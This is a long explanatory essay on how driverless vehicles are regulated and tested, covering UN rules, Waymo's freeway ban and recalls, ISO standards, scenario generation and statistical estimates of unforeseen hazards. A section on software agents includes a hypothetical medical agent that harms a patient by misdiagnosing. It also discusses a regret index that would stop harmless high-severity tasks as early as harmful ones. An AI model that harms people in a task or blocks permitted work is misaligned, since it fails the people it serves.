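The manufacturer has to present a safety case of claims, arguments and evidence instead of numbers. The case describes the operational design domain and shows how the design deals with the hazards there. The evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and public roads, and the manufacturer must show that its simulations are credible. Authorities examine the case and check whether the scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions. They also audit the company's safety management system, which covers a vehicle's whole life. Once the vehicles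 are in service, the manufacturer must monitor them and report significant safety events.

### When the vehicle has no fallback user

The UN rules distinguish automated features that have a fallback user (ADSF-1) from those that don't (ADSF-2). Under the January draft, an ADSF-1 feature had to check that its user was awake and correctly seated before handing over control. An ADSF-2 feature has no fallback user, so it must itself bring the vehicle to a "mitigated risk condition", the rules' counterpart to the minimal risk condition.

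According to a British proposal from April 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a system must have strategies for detecting and responding to orders from police and other "road safety agents", such as to pull over, move out of the way or avoid a certain road. The orders might come by siren, loudspeaker or written sign. An ADSF-1 feature can respond by handing control to its user. For other vehicles, the proposal mentions remote intervention or letting the officer drive. Both options put a person back in charge, which suggests that the drafters did not expect the software to understand every order.

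The January draft also required the vehicle to remain stationary after a crash unless a road safety agent directed otherwise. This rule would have stopped the San Francisco robotaxi from pulling over with a pedestrian underneath it. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a trade group whose members make most of the vehicles sold in the United States, objected that help may be far away in some areas. A vehicle that waits for an officer on an unlit rural road could cause a second crash, so this duty may need exceptions that a driver would make without being told.

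The drafters left some details for later. In April, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), they recommended deleting an explanation of one clause because it implied differences between ADSF-1 and ADSF-2 fallbacks that they had not fully explored. They amended the fallback requirements again before the vote in June. A guidance document dated 13 November covers driving in normal, critical and failure situations and the structure of the safety case. It is meant to help authorities apply both sets of rules consistently.

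### Safety cases and fixed tests

US law requires vehicle safety standards to be objective, and manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles comply. Self-certification is fairly simple when a standard specifies a test and a passing result, but a safety case has no passing score, so somebody has to judge whether its argument is convincing.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation supported adopting the global rules but criticised this part of them. It argued that nobody can currently measure the performance of a competent and careful driver, and asked for measurable criteria based on scenarios. Until those exist, it would rely on the absence of unreasonable risk. That criterion is hardly more precise, because ISO 26262 defines unreasonable risk as risk that is unacceptable under "valid societal moral concepts", which track tests cannot measure either.

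The Alliance also complained that the draft did not specify how many "reasonably foreseeable" scenarios were enough, which left manufacturers with an infinite number of possible tests. The complaint is fair, but any regulation would face this problem because the situations a car can meet on the road are unlimited. A fixed list of tests would give manufacturers a clear end point, but it would omit other situations, and manufacturers could tune their vehicles to the list. With a driver-assistance feature, the driver is still there to handle the situations the tests omit. A driverless car has no driver to do this, so a fixed test is a much weaker guarantee of its safety.

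The Alliance's doubts about the reviewers are harder to answer. It claimed that no country has the technical capacity to assess safety cases as deeply as the draft requires. It also noted that the draft did not specify what qualifications an independent reviewer needs, or whether the reviewer may work for the manufacturer. Carmakers have an interest in lighter supervision, but these doubts still matter because a safety case offers little protection if nobody outside the company can find its mistakes.

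Supporters see the flexibility as an advantage. In the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), Siddartha Khastgir welcomed rules that do not depend on a particular technology or use, and expected them to keep countries from each taking a different approach. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, explained that the rules rely more on the safety case, the management system and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests. Monitoring is especially important for unforeseen situations because it can reveal a duty that both the manufacturer and the reviewer missed, although only after a vehicle has failed to perform it.

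The international motoring federation FIA took a similar view in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026). It called the rules a beginning and said the true test would be how the vehicles perform on the road.

Countries can still combine the two methods. The January draft of the global rules would allow an authority to run its own tests to confirm the claims in a safety case. China's representative told the drafting body in January that her country was basing a national regulation on the draft, with additional and more detailed provisions.

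## Deciding which situations the design must cover

When a driverless taxi company finds a situation its cars cannot handle, it can extend the design to cover that situation or narrow the operational design domain so that the cars meet it less often. Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues observed in *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (2022) that most automated driving systems then heading for deployment relied on a carefully defined domain, because it kept specifying their behaviour manageable.

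Specification is difficult even in a narrow domain. The UK Highway Code, for example, tells drivers who have just overtaken to "move back to the left as soon as you can", but without cutting in. It also tells them not to pull out in a way that makes another driver slow down. Learners find out what these rules mean from an instructor, who spends much of the time on special cases. A machine needs a more explicit specification, which for the second rule includes assumptions about what other drivers will do.

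Limiting the conditions in which the car operates leaves fewer situations for the design to cover, but the company has to define those limits, and the car has to detect when it reaches them.

### Writing a domain as attributes

California's regulations define a domain by its geographic area, road types, speed range, environmental conditions and other constraints. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, follows this pattern. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), a filing with the state's utilities commission, describes its domain as follows:

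| Attribute | Waymo's approved domain in California |
|---|---|
| Road type | Freeways, highways, city streets, rural roads, parking lots, driveways |
| Speed | All speed limits |
| Weather | All conditions except widespread snow or ice on the road |
| Time | All hours of day and night |
| Area | Mapped parts of Northern and Southern California |

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved this domain in November 2025. The utilities commission approved the accompanying passenger safety plan on 14 August 2026 (CPUC, 2026). Waymo can also tighten the domain's limits from day to day, for some or all of its cars, at certain hours or around certain road features.

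The description does not mention construction sites or police directing traffic, so a car may meet either without leaving its domain. (This is a summary for a regulator, and Waymo's engineers presumably work from something far more detailed.)

To test a system across its domain, engineers divide each attribute into a few values, and the number of combinations grows quickly, as it does for training data. Ten attributes with five values each give 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, combinations. A computer simulating one combination per minute would need more than 18 years to simulate them all, and an eleventh attribute with five values would multiply that time by five.

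Narrowing one attribute makes little difference to the number of combinations. Ruling out one of five kinds of weather removes a fifth of them and leaves 7.8 million. Ruling out one value of every attribute leaves about a million. The number is a poor guide to risk, though, since a ban on driving in snow removes as many combinations in Chicago as in Los Angeles but matters much more in Chicago.

Testers can also choose to cover only every pair of values, which takes a few dozen well-chosen tests in this example. They may then miss hazards that arise only when three or more conditions occur together. Hodge and colleagues mention an obstacle that is dangerous only when other obstacles stand in particular places.

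### Waymo leaves the freeways, twice

Waymo expanded onto freeways around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in 2025. It stopped using them in May 2026, after several cars had driven into sections closed for construction. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reported that cars had driven past ramp closure signs. In June, Waymo filed a federal recall report describing more than a dozen such incursions, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. For driverless cars, a recall is often a software update.

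*Waymos Are Starting To Run On Freeways Again* (Holt, 2026) reported that Waymo's freeway service was restarting on 29 July. According to *Waymo Resumes Freeway Operations After Software Fix* (NewsTalk 1230, 2026), a software update improved how the cars recognised scenes and chose routes.

The problem came back within four months. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November, and that the next day a car in San Francisco tried to get past highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Potter adds that an officer swerved in front of the car to slow it down.

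On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless vehicles on any freeway in the state, calling them an "imminent hazard" to public safety. The company then paused freeway rides in its other markets, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. It continued to carry passengers on ordinary streets. It also kept testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, so a person could again take over on the roads where its cars had struggled.

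Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November, which covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Waymo was still working on the remedy for closed freeway lanes, according to *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026). By the end of November, no one had reported that freeway rides had resumed anywhere. The DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, and has given no timetable.

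Waymo stopped driving on whole freeways, although the trouble was mainly with closed lanes. A narrower restriction, such as "freeways except where a lane is closed", would work only if the car could recognise closures, which it had failed to do, or had a map of them that was always up to date. A company can restrict a domain only by conditions that its cars or staff can detect, so the restriction may have to be much broader than the problem.

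Waymo reported no injuries or collisions in the freeway closures, and says its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The DMV acted on a specific danger to construction workers rather than on Waymo's overall record, much as recommended by Koopman and Widen, who define safety as a set of constraints. The ban doesn't remove all the risk from the affected journeys, because passengers who still take a Waymo now travel on city streets, among pedestrians and cyclists.

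### The four areas of ISO 21448

ISO 21448, the car industry's standard for hazards that arise without any component breaking, sorts scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether the system handles them safely:

| | Safe | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| **Unknown** | Area 4 | Area 3 |

A hazardous scenario contains at least one triggering condition, a specific circumstance that turns a gap in the specification or a limit of performance into hazardous behaviour. The second of Waymo's November recalls followed a collision in which a car had obeyed a police officer directing traffic at an intersection, and then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. The obstruction seems to have been the triggering condition. The public accounts don't show whether the engineers had failed to specify that an officer's order still applies when the officer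 is out of sight, or the software had failed to do what they specified.

In a simulation, engineers can define the term exactly. Hodge and colleagues let θ stand for a fully specified scenario that runs from time 0 to time T, and g(t) for the system's margin of safety at time t, such as its distance from the nearest obstacle minus the required minimum. Then:

TC(θ) = 1 if g(t) < 0 at any time t between 0 and T, and 0 otherwise

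The scenario counts as a triggering condition if the margin is negative even for a moment.

The standard's clauses follow the order in which engineers work. Engineers first look for triggering conditions. They reduce the risk from those they find until, as Hodge and colleagues put it, further reduction would cost far more than it was worth. They then plan their tests, check the known scenarios, and search for unknown ones with methods such as simulation and randomised scenarios.

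Discovering a hazardous scenario moves it from area 3 to area 2. Fixing the system moves it from area 2 to area 1, while narrowing the domain to exclude the scenario removes it from the table. A team that searches well will see its list of known hazards grow at first, which may alarm its managers even though the vehicle is no more dangerous than before. The table does not show how many hazardous scenarios remain in area 3.

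A software fix may not be enough to move a scenario into area 1. Late in 2025, Waymo updated its software to stop its cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. US regulators are now investigating whether the update failed, and Claims Journal reports that most of the violations happened after the company said the remedy was in place. Closed freeway lanes also caused trouble again after a fix. One possible reason is that "a closed lane" covers many scenarios, some with cones and others with barriers or parked trucks, and a fix that engineers have tested on some of them may not work on the rest.

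### What ISO/PAS 8800 asks of the data

ISO/PAS 8800, the specification for AI safety in road vehicles, covers the learned components. According to Hodge and colleagues, it sets objectives but leaves the methods to developers. It requires developers to generate artificial edge-case scenarios. They use these to look for gaps in the data and the model, find behaviour that varies from run to run, and check how well the model copes with inputs unlike its training data.

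An average score on a fixed set of test images can hide such gaps. Suppose a detector is tested on 10,000 images of pedestrians, of which 100 show construction workers in heavy rain. If it finds 99.5% of the ordinary pedestrians but only half of the workers, its overall score is still 99%. The engineers will see the problem only if they calculate a separate score for the workers, and they need enough images of workers to make that score reliable. They can add artificial images to get enough, although a detector that works in simulated rain may still fail in real rain.

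### From a sentence to a test

Engineers describe scenarios at three levels. A functional scenario is a description in words, a logical scenario gives each parameter a range, and a concrete scenario gives each one a single value. Here is an invented example based on a closed lane:

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Functional | At night on a freeway, the car approaches a lane closed by cones while a truck drives in the next lane. |
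| Logical | Speed 80–110 km/h; first cone visible at 60–250 m; 0–4 cones missing; truck 0–40 m behind; rain 0–10 mm per hour |
| Concrete | Speed 100 km/h; first cone visible at 120 m; 2 cones missing; truck 12 m behind; no rain |

Five values for each of the five parameters would give 3,125 concrete scenarios. In the one shown, a car that brakes at 4 m/s², the target rate in UN Regulation 157 for a minimum risk manoeuvre, needs about 96 metres to stop, which leaves it less than a second to recognise the cones. At 110 km/h with the first cone visible at 60 metres, it would have to brake immediately, and almost as hard as a car can on a dry road. Writing down the ranges has therefore revealed a requirement that the car already be going slower when it can't see far enough ahead.

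But no choice of values turns this scenario into the one on Interstate 280, where patrol vehicles were holding back traffic. Someone has to think of that scenario and describe it in a different sentence at the functional level.

### Using language models to write difficult tests

Hodge and colleagues built a program that searches for difficult concrete scenarios. They tried it on a simulated robot that has to visit numbered tiles along the wall of a round room in the right order without hitting obstacles. The robot has seven lidar beams and no sensor at the back. It had learned to navigate by trial and error over 15 million randomly generated scenarios.

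One language model writes layouts of obstacles and tiles from written descriptions of the room, the robot and the safety requirements. A second model criticises each layout, and the first revises it. Ordinary software checks the layout's format before it goes to the simulator, which runs it 50 times because the robot's choices are partly random.

If the robot succeeds in 45 or fewer of the 50 runs, has more than 24 collisions, or visits less than three-quarters of the tiles on average, the first model writes variations on that layout. Otherwise, it uses short descriptions of recent layouts to try to produce a different one. The process runs on one laptop, so a small company could use it without sending confidential safety data elsewhere.

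For comparison, two simpler programs placed everything at random. Both used 1 to 20 tiles, but one used 1 to 10 obstacles and the other used 5 to 10. Each of the three methods produced 512 layouts and 25,600 runs.

The language models' layouts led to fewer successful runs and more collisions than either random method. The layout with the worst average score had a dense cluster of obstacles near the robot's starting point. Over 50 runs, the robot had 89 collisions and ran out of time 15 times. An earlier version of the same layout had caused 144 collisions, but the models then thinned out the obstacles near the start to reduce collisions, which made the layout a weaker stress test. Hodge and colleagues noticed a related fault, in which the program sometimes turned a difficult layout into an easy one when it was supposed to write variations.

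The two triggering conditions they identified were the cluster near the start and a blocked tile that forced the robot to reverse without seeing behind it. An engineer might have guessed the second from the list of sensors, but the program also provided a layout that reproduces it.

The reason the layouts were harder is less clear. The language models usually chose ten obstacles and 20 tiles, the most that the instructions allowed, while the random methods spread their choices across the range. More obstacles and tiles generally make the task harder wherever they are placed. The study doesn't include a comparison with ten obstacles and 20 tiles placed at random, which would have shown how much the arrangement mattered. Some layouts also broke the rules by having more than ten obstacles, so failures on those layouts may lie outside the domain.

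The program covered less of the room than the random methods, because it favoured patterns such as circles and T-junctions. One of the random methods also found a very difficult layout by chance. Hodge and colleagues therefore recommend using both approaches. So far they have tested one robot among stationary obstacles, in conditions much simpler than those on a street.

### Listing the ways a camera image can go wrong

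Scenarios usually describe what is in front of the car, but the camera may also be dirty, scratched or out of position. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a systematic way to turn such problems into requirements.

Engineers start with an existing list of 30 factors that can degrade a car's camera and keep those that change the brightness or position of pixels. The example in the paper has 22 factors in five groups: manufacturing variation, ageing, use, environment and interactions with the rest of the car. Each factor has two or three states. For example, a lens may have no significant scratches, minor ones that the software tolerates, or serious ones that impair detection.

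The engineers then list the combinations of states within each group, leaving out those that make no sense. The six factors in the "use" group have 144 possible combinations, of which 108 remain. Every row of the resulting table becomes part of a requirement. For example, one existing requirement is that when the car is 50 metres from a crossing, the software must identify pedestrians on or near it in their correct positions. The new version requires it to do so under the conditions in a particular row, such as the first, in which nothing is wrong with the camera.

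The five tables have 252 rows in total, which is manageable. But conditions from different groups can occur together, such as a scratched lens (use) and poor light (environment), and combining all five groups gives about 80 million rows. Shahbeigi and colleagues leave the question of which combinations matter most to future work. Their position paper includes no experiments, so it doesn't show that the method finds anything experienced engineers would miss.

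If a serious scratch is defined as one that impairs detection, the software cannot be required to detect pedestrians normally in the rows that contain one. Those rows need a different requirement. For example, the software could be required to detect the scratch and take the car out of service, or be allowed to perform somewhat worse within stated limits.

### Requirements that allow some deviation

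Jon Whittle and colleagues introduced RELAX in 2009 as a language for requirements of the second kind in self-adaptive systems, which change their own behaviour as conditions change. Engineers first decide which requirements must always hold and which the system may satisfy only partly when conditions are bad. They then write the flexible ones with phrases such as AS EARLY AS POSSIBLE, AS MANY AS POSSIBLE and AS CLOSE AS POSSIBLE TO.

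Take an invented requirement for a driverless taxi:

- **Fixed:** The taxi SHALL keep a gap of two seconds behind the vehicle ahead.
- **Relaxed:** The taxi SHALL keep a gap AS CLOSE AS POSSIBLE TO two seconds behind the vehicle ahead.

The engineers also record what makes the requirement uncertain (other drivers may cut in), what the taxi can measure (distance by radar, and its own speed), and how those measurements relate to the gap.

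RELAX uses fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. The engineers might allow a deviation of up to one second, so that the degree of satisfaction is:

satisfaction = max(0, 1 − |gap − 2|)

If another car cuts in and leaves a gap of 1.6 seconds, the taxi has broken the fixed requirement but satisfies the relaxed one to a degree of 0.6. It should then ease off until the gap is near two seconds again, but the requirement not to collide stays fixed, so it should not brake so hard that the car behind hits it.

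A relaxed requirement doesn't list the reasons the gap might shrink, so it also covers reasons that nobody foresaw. The Highway Code's "as soon as you can" works the same way. But somebody still has to choose the right quantity, and the taxi has to measure it correctly. If the radar misses the vehicle ahead, the taxi will calculate a comfortable gap to something further away. Designers could also misuse the flexibility by relaxing a requirement that ought to be fixed.

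### Deciding in advance when a software agent should stop

Software agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as email or databases, raise similar questions. *Regret Dominates Surprise* (Almohammadi, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) gives the example of a medical agent that encounters a rare but harmless heart rhythm. It has no category for "unknown", so it diagnoses cardiac arrest and gives the patient an electric shock. Calling a caregiver would have been safer, but nobody had required the agent to compare the two actions.

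They want engineers to settle such choices before deployment, using two signals, surprise and regret. Surprise is a yes-or-no signal that an outcome the engineers did not anticipate has occurred. Regret is meant to measure how much better another available action would have been. In workshops, engineers look for possible regrets by asking, "How could the system succeed functionally but fail ethically or safely?"

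While the agent runs, it calculates a regret index between 0 and 1:

index = min(1, P × S / T)

P starts at 0.1 and grows by about 16% each time the agent prompts the user. S combines how slowly the user responds with how often they refuse or abandon a task. T is the user's remaining trust, which starts at 1 and shrinks as regret accumulates. In one example, a care-home resident takes 15 seconds to answer prompts that should take five, which contributes to an S of 1.58. The index is about 0.27 after two unanswered prompts, when T is 0.8, and about 0.56 after five prompts, when T is 0.6.

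Under the default settings, the agent carries on as usual when regret is below 0.6, unless it detects something surprising, in which case it may slow down or ask for more information. At 0.6 or above, it must interrupt its task or switch to a safe mode. Above a higher threshold, it calls a person. Regret takes priority over surprise, so a broken sensor that reports nothing unusual can't stop the agent from responding to high regret.

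In 100 simulated trials in which the surprise sensor had frozen, the full method never missed a failure, while a method that relied on surprise alone missed it in 96. This result is largely expected, since the second method depended entirely on the frozen sensor. The user's responses were also simulated.

Almohammadi and colleagues then applied the index to recordings of seven language models attempting 208 harmful tasks. It raised Claude Haiku 4.5's refusal rate from 84.1% to 90.9% and GPT-OSS-120B's from 95.5% to 100%. It hardly changed the rates of the other five models, which had refused fewer than 7% of the tasks. They conclude that the method strengthens a model's safety training but can't replace it.

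Even the gains are hard to interpret. There was no user whose response times could go into the formula, so the researchers used a severity score for each type of harm, such as 9.5 for cybercrime and 4 for copyright. With no refusals or abandoned tasks, a score of 9.5 pushes the index past 0.6 at the second step, whatever the agent is doing. A harmless security task with the same score would be stopped just as early, but this part of the study didn't include harmless tasks.

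The method is also awkward for an agent that works alone, because the index depends on a user who responds and the last resort is a person who takes over. An agent that runs overnight unattended would need another source of evidence and another last resort. Its designers would still find the workshop question useful.

### What the authors of a list fail to imagine

One objection to all these methods is that they start from something a person wrote down. Abeywickrama and colleagues accept that designers can hardly anticipate in full how autonomous systems will interact with people and their surroundings. Hodge and colleagues' program can rearrange obstacles and tiles, but it will never produce a wet floor or a second robot because its format can't represent them. A company could therefore test every combination on its list and still learn nothing about a hazard missing from it.

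Supporters of systematic lists can reply that people find it easier to think of single conditions than of combinations. An engineer may list windscreen distortion and low light without picturing them together, but a table of combinations will include the pair. Random search also helps because it doesn't select layouts by how interesting they seem. Language models may suggest situations that a team would miss, and Hodge and colleagues propose switching between several models to get more variety. However, models trained on much the same text may omit the same situations.

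Experience on the road can reveal situations that designers did not imagine, but only after a vehicle encounters them. Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway lanes before the company recalled them, putting construction workers and others at risk.

Listing effects instead of causes is more promising. Shahbeigi and colleagues classify camera problems by what they do to the pixels. If engineers require the software to cope with a dark patch in the image, that requirement covers mud, a leaf and any other cause of the patch, including ones they never thought of. There are still many possible effects, but probably far fewer than causes.

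This works only for effects that the engineers have thought to describe. The camera list leaves out reflections that create a ghost image of an object, because they aren't a regular form of degradation. An image with a ghost car may be sharp and well lit, so a check for dark or displaced pixels could pass it while the taxi brakes for a car that isn't there.

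## Estimating what remains unforeseen

Engineers cannot list the hazards they have overlooked, but they can sometimes estimate how often a vehicle will meet one. They need this estimate to judge whether the design envelope is wide enough, and ordinary verification doesn't provide it. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) points out that engineers often check a system against a model of its surroundings, and nobody can model something they don't know about. Such a model therefore omits the unknown hazardous scenarios in ISO 21448. Statistical methods start from counts of past events, so they don't require anyone to describe the missing hazards.

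### Many kinds of rare event

In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman defines an edge case as something scarce in the training data or missing from it, even if people consider it common. Sometimes every part of an edge case is familiar. For example, a pedestrian resting a hand on the pole of a stop sign looks much like a road worker holding up a stop sign on a pole. A car should stop at the fixed sign and drive on once the way is clear, but it should wait at the worker's sign until the worker turns it round.

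Koopman compares collecting driving data to studying a million lottery tickets to learn the odds. The sample would contain plenty of small prizes but probably none of $1 million or more. Severe crashes are similarly rare per mile. Driving also involves a huge number of different rare events, which together carry too much risk to ignore. Statisticians call this a heavy-tailed distribution.

An invented fleet shows what this does to a policy of fixing problems as they appear. The fleet meets three groups of surprises, and each group produces one surprise per 10,000 miles:

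- 100 kinds that each occur once in a million miles
- 10,000 kinds that each occur once in 100 million miles
- 1 million kinds that each occur once in 10 billion miles

Engineers fix each kind perfectly the first time a car meets it.

| Miles driven so far | Surprises per 10,000 miles from then on |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 |
| 10 million | 1.9 |
| 100 million | 1.4 |
| 1 billion | 0.9 |
| 10 billion | 0.4 |

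The first 10 million miles eliminate nearly all the surprises in the first group. After that, ten times as much driving removes only about half a surprise per 10,000 miles. Waymo said in a safety update that it was driving more than 4 million miles a week. At that pace, a billion miles would take nearly five years.

Koopman concludes that companies may never collect enough cases, particularly because a changing world keeps producing new ones. He accepts that they need to catch only enough cases for people to tolerate the remaining risk. He thinks that point is easily a decade away, if it can be reached at all, and that robotaxis will need remote human help in the meantime.

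His essay is meant to give an intuition and does not measure how heavy the tail is. The million kinds in the last group might also need far fewer than a million fixes. A car that has learned to stop for a mattress may stop for a sofa too, and a general rule such as slowing down when the scene makes no sense covers many situations. The argument is strongest for situations that each need a different response, like the two stop signs.

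### How many miles without a failure are enough

A simple formula known as the rule of three shows how much a clean record can prove. Let f be the chance of a failure in any one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − f)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05

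n × ln(1 − f) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When f is small, ln(1 − f) is almost exactly −f, so:

f ≈ 3/n

With 95% confidence, the failure rate is therefore no higher than about 3/n. This is why the earlier example required 30,000 hours of driving to show that a behaviour occurred less than once in 10,000 hours.

For road deaths, the distances are much longer. Koopman compares the risk of dying in a crash during each mile driven in the US to the chance of winning the Powerball jackpot with three tickets, which works out at roughly one death per 97 million miles. A company would need about 290 million miles without a death to show that its cars were at least that safe, or about 460 million if one death occurred. Showing that the cars were ten times safer would take 2.9 billion miles without a death.

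Leahy and colleagues object to relying on this kind of evidence because the company would have to run an unverified system in public while collecting the data. In their example, one car would have to drive non-stop for about 340 years without an accident to show that it meets a requirement of fewer than one accident in a million hours. They propose that engineers break the requirement down into requirements for the system's functions, which can be checked sooner.

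The rule also assumes that the system and its surroundings stay the same. Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, warns that every software update, equipment change or new service area can make past data a worse guide to the future. Suppose a company drives 4 million miles a week and releases new software every month, so that each release covers about 17 million miles. Even if nobody dies, that distance shows only that the release causes no more than one death per 6 million miles, a limit about 17 times the human rate. The company can reply that most of the software hasn't changed, but it needs evidence about the design as well as mileage to support that argument.

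### The chance that the next surprise is new

A log of surprises contains information about the kinds that are not in it yet. Suppose a company has logged 2,000 surprises and sorted them into kinds, and 400 of the surprises are the only one of their kind. The Good-Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, is:

chance that the next surprise is new ≈ events of kinds seen exactly once / all events = 400/2,000 = 20%

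This is because 400 of the 2,000 events in the log are each the only one of their kind. An event picked at random therefore has a 20% chance of being new to someone who has seen the other 1,999, and the next event should have about the same chance.

If kind i makes up a share sᵢ of all surprises, the expected number of kinds seen exactly once in N surprises is the sum of N × sᵢ × (1 − sᵢ)ᴺ⁻¹ over all kinds. Dividing by N gives the sum of sᵢ × (1 − sᵢ)ᴺ⁻¹, which is the chance that a surprise is of a kind that does not appear among N − 1 others.

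By this estimate, about 20% of the original surprises would still occur even if the company perfectly fixed every kind of surprise in its log, so L in the harm-rate formula would fall only fivefold. Replacing the driver in the earlier example required a hundredfold cut. To achieve that through fixes alone, the company would need a log in which at most 20 of the 2,000 surprises were the only one of their kind.

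The company can't infer from the estimate how many kinds are missing, because the 20% could consist of a thousand kinds or a million. It also can't infer how dangerous they are.

The estimate also assumes that the events are independent and come from an unchanging mix. If the company expands to a snowy city and a quarter of its surprises now involve snow, which never appeared in the old log, the chance that the next surprise is new rises from 20% to 40% (a quarter, plus 20% of the other three-quarters). No one could have predicted this from the log. Fixes also change the mix, so the log should come from a single version of the software.

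Someone also has to notice the surprises. Austin's school district has cameras on all 519 of its buses to catch drivers who pass them illegally. Koopman suspects in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that many more Waymo cars pass buses unrecorded in places without such cameras. The Los Angeles district told Education Week (2026) that it had no documented violations around its buses, which could mean that drivers and robotaxis committed none or that nobody was recording them.

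### Why confidence in the design matters more than test hours

Both methods treat the vehicle as a sealed box and count what comes out. Rushby describes an alternative that also uses what engineers know about the design. It comes from Strigini, Littlewood and colleagues at City University in London. They calculate the chance that a system survives n hours without a failure as:

survival probability = p + (1 − p)(1 − f)ⁿ

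Here p is the probability the engineers assign to the system having no faults. A system without faults never fails, so the first term is the same however long the system runs. The chance that the system has a fault is 1 − p. If it has one, f is the chance that it fails in any one hour, and (1 − f)ⁿ is the chance that it runs for n hours without failing.

Suppose the probability p that a system has no faults is 0.9, and a faulty system would fail once in 100,000 hours on average. A faulty system has a 37% chance of running for 100,000 hours without failure, so the overall chance of no failure in that time is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.37, or about 94%. Over a billion hours, roughly the combined working life of all airplanes of one type, a faulty system has practically no chance of avoiding failure, so the overall chance falls to p, or 90%.

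Flight tests can cover about 100,000 hours. Rushby says that if engineers knew only that a system had run that long without failing, they could give it about a 50% chance of running another 100,000 hours without failure and a negligible chance of reaching a billion.

Engineers rarely know f, so the conservative version of the method assumes whichever value gives the worst result. The worst kind of fault is rare enough to stay hidden during the tests but common enough to appear later. The table shows the lowest chance, under that assumption, that a system will complete the rest of its planned hours without a failure:

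| Initial confidence that there are no faults (p) | Before any testing | After a tenth of the planned hours without failure | After half of the planned hours without failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 60% | 83% |
| 90% | 90% | 93% | 97% |
| 99% | 99% | 99.3% | 99.7% |

Starting with 99% confidence instead of 90% raises the figure more than running half of the planned hours without a failure. A tenth of an airliner's planned hours is 100 million, a thousand times what flight tests can cover. After real flight tests, the figure in the middle row would still be about 90%. That isn't very reassuring, because a regulator who approved ten airplane types on this basis should expect one of them to have a fault.

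Rushby's answer to this problem is to start with a small fleet. A new airplane type flies relatively few hours in its first six months because only a few airplanes are in service, so flight tests provide enough evidence to justify that period. If no failure occurs, those months provide evidence for the next six, when more airplanes are flying. If a fault appears, the operators can ground the fleet while engineers fix it, as happened with the Boeing 787. A robotaxi company can expand in the same way, although frequent software updates make its earlier months less useful as evidence.

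The bigger problem is justifying a value for p. Engineers normally gain this confidence by checking a design against its written requirements, but learned components largely lack such requirements. No one could justifiably be 90% sure that nothing unforeseen would ever cause the car to fail on a public street. Rushby mentions a weaker claim, that any remaining faults are very unlikely to cause a failure, but engineers would need evidence for that too. If they simply assume that p is 0.9, their answer will be precise but unsupported.

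### Waymo's first 271 million miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. It compares its crashes with those that average human drivers would be expected to have over the same distance in the same areas:

| Type of crash | Human drivers (expected) | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | about 1,020 | about 180 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% fewer |
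| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% fewer |
| Injury in a collision between two vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% fewer |
| Injury when one vehicle runs into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% fewer |

Chance cannot explain a difference this large. Three serious crashes is a small count, but even if Waymo was lucky, its long-run average for that distance is probably no more than nine.

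The comparison with human drivers is also fairly careful. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. Waymo raised the human injury figure to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported, but without that correction the reduction would still be about 74%. Waymo did not adjust for time of day. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a sober, attentive driver would be harder to beat.

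An independent study supports the overall result. According to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety analysed about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024 and found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than for human drivers. In Austin, however, the rate was higher than for human drivers. Waymo's own figures, which run to mid-2026 and count injury crashes, show an 84% reduction in Austin.

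The record is much weaker evidence about the rarest events. Waymo does not report deaths separately because it has not driven far enough for a meaningful comparison. At the national rate, human drivers would have about three deaths in 271 million miles, so even a record with no deaths would barely show that Waymo was as safe as human drivers.

An average can also hide what Koopman calls a "risk hot spot", where harm is concentrated in one situation or group of people. Waymo's low pedestrian figure is good evidence against a general shift of risk onto pedestrians, but a narrower hot spot would be harder to detect. If its cars seriously injured a child near a school bus once every 100 million miles, Waymo would have about six serious crashes instead of three, and its headline figure would fall only from 95% to 90%.

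The comparison leaves out freeways, where Waymo's cars drove into closed lanes. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, the cars also might slow down for a flooded lane on faster roads without stopping. Both problems became known while the company's crash record was excellent.

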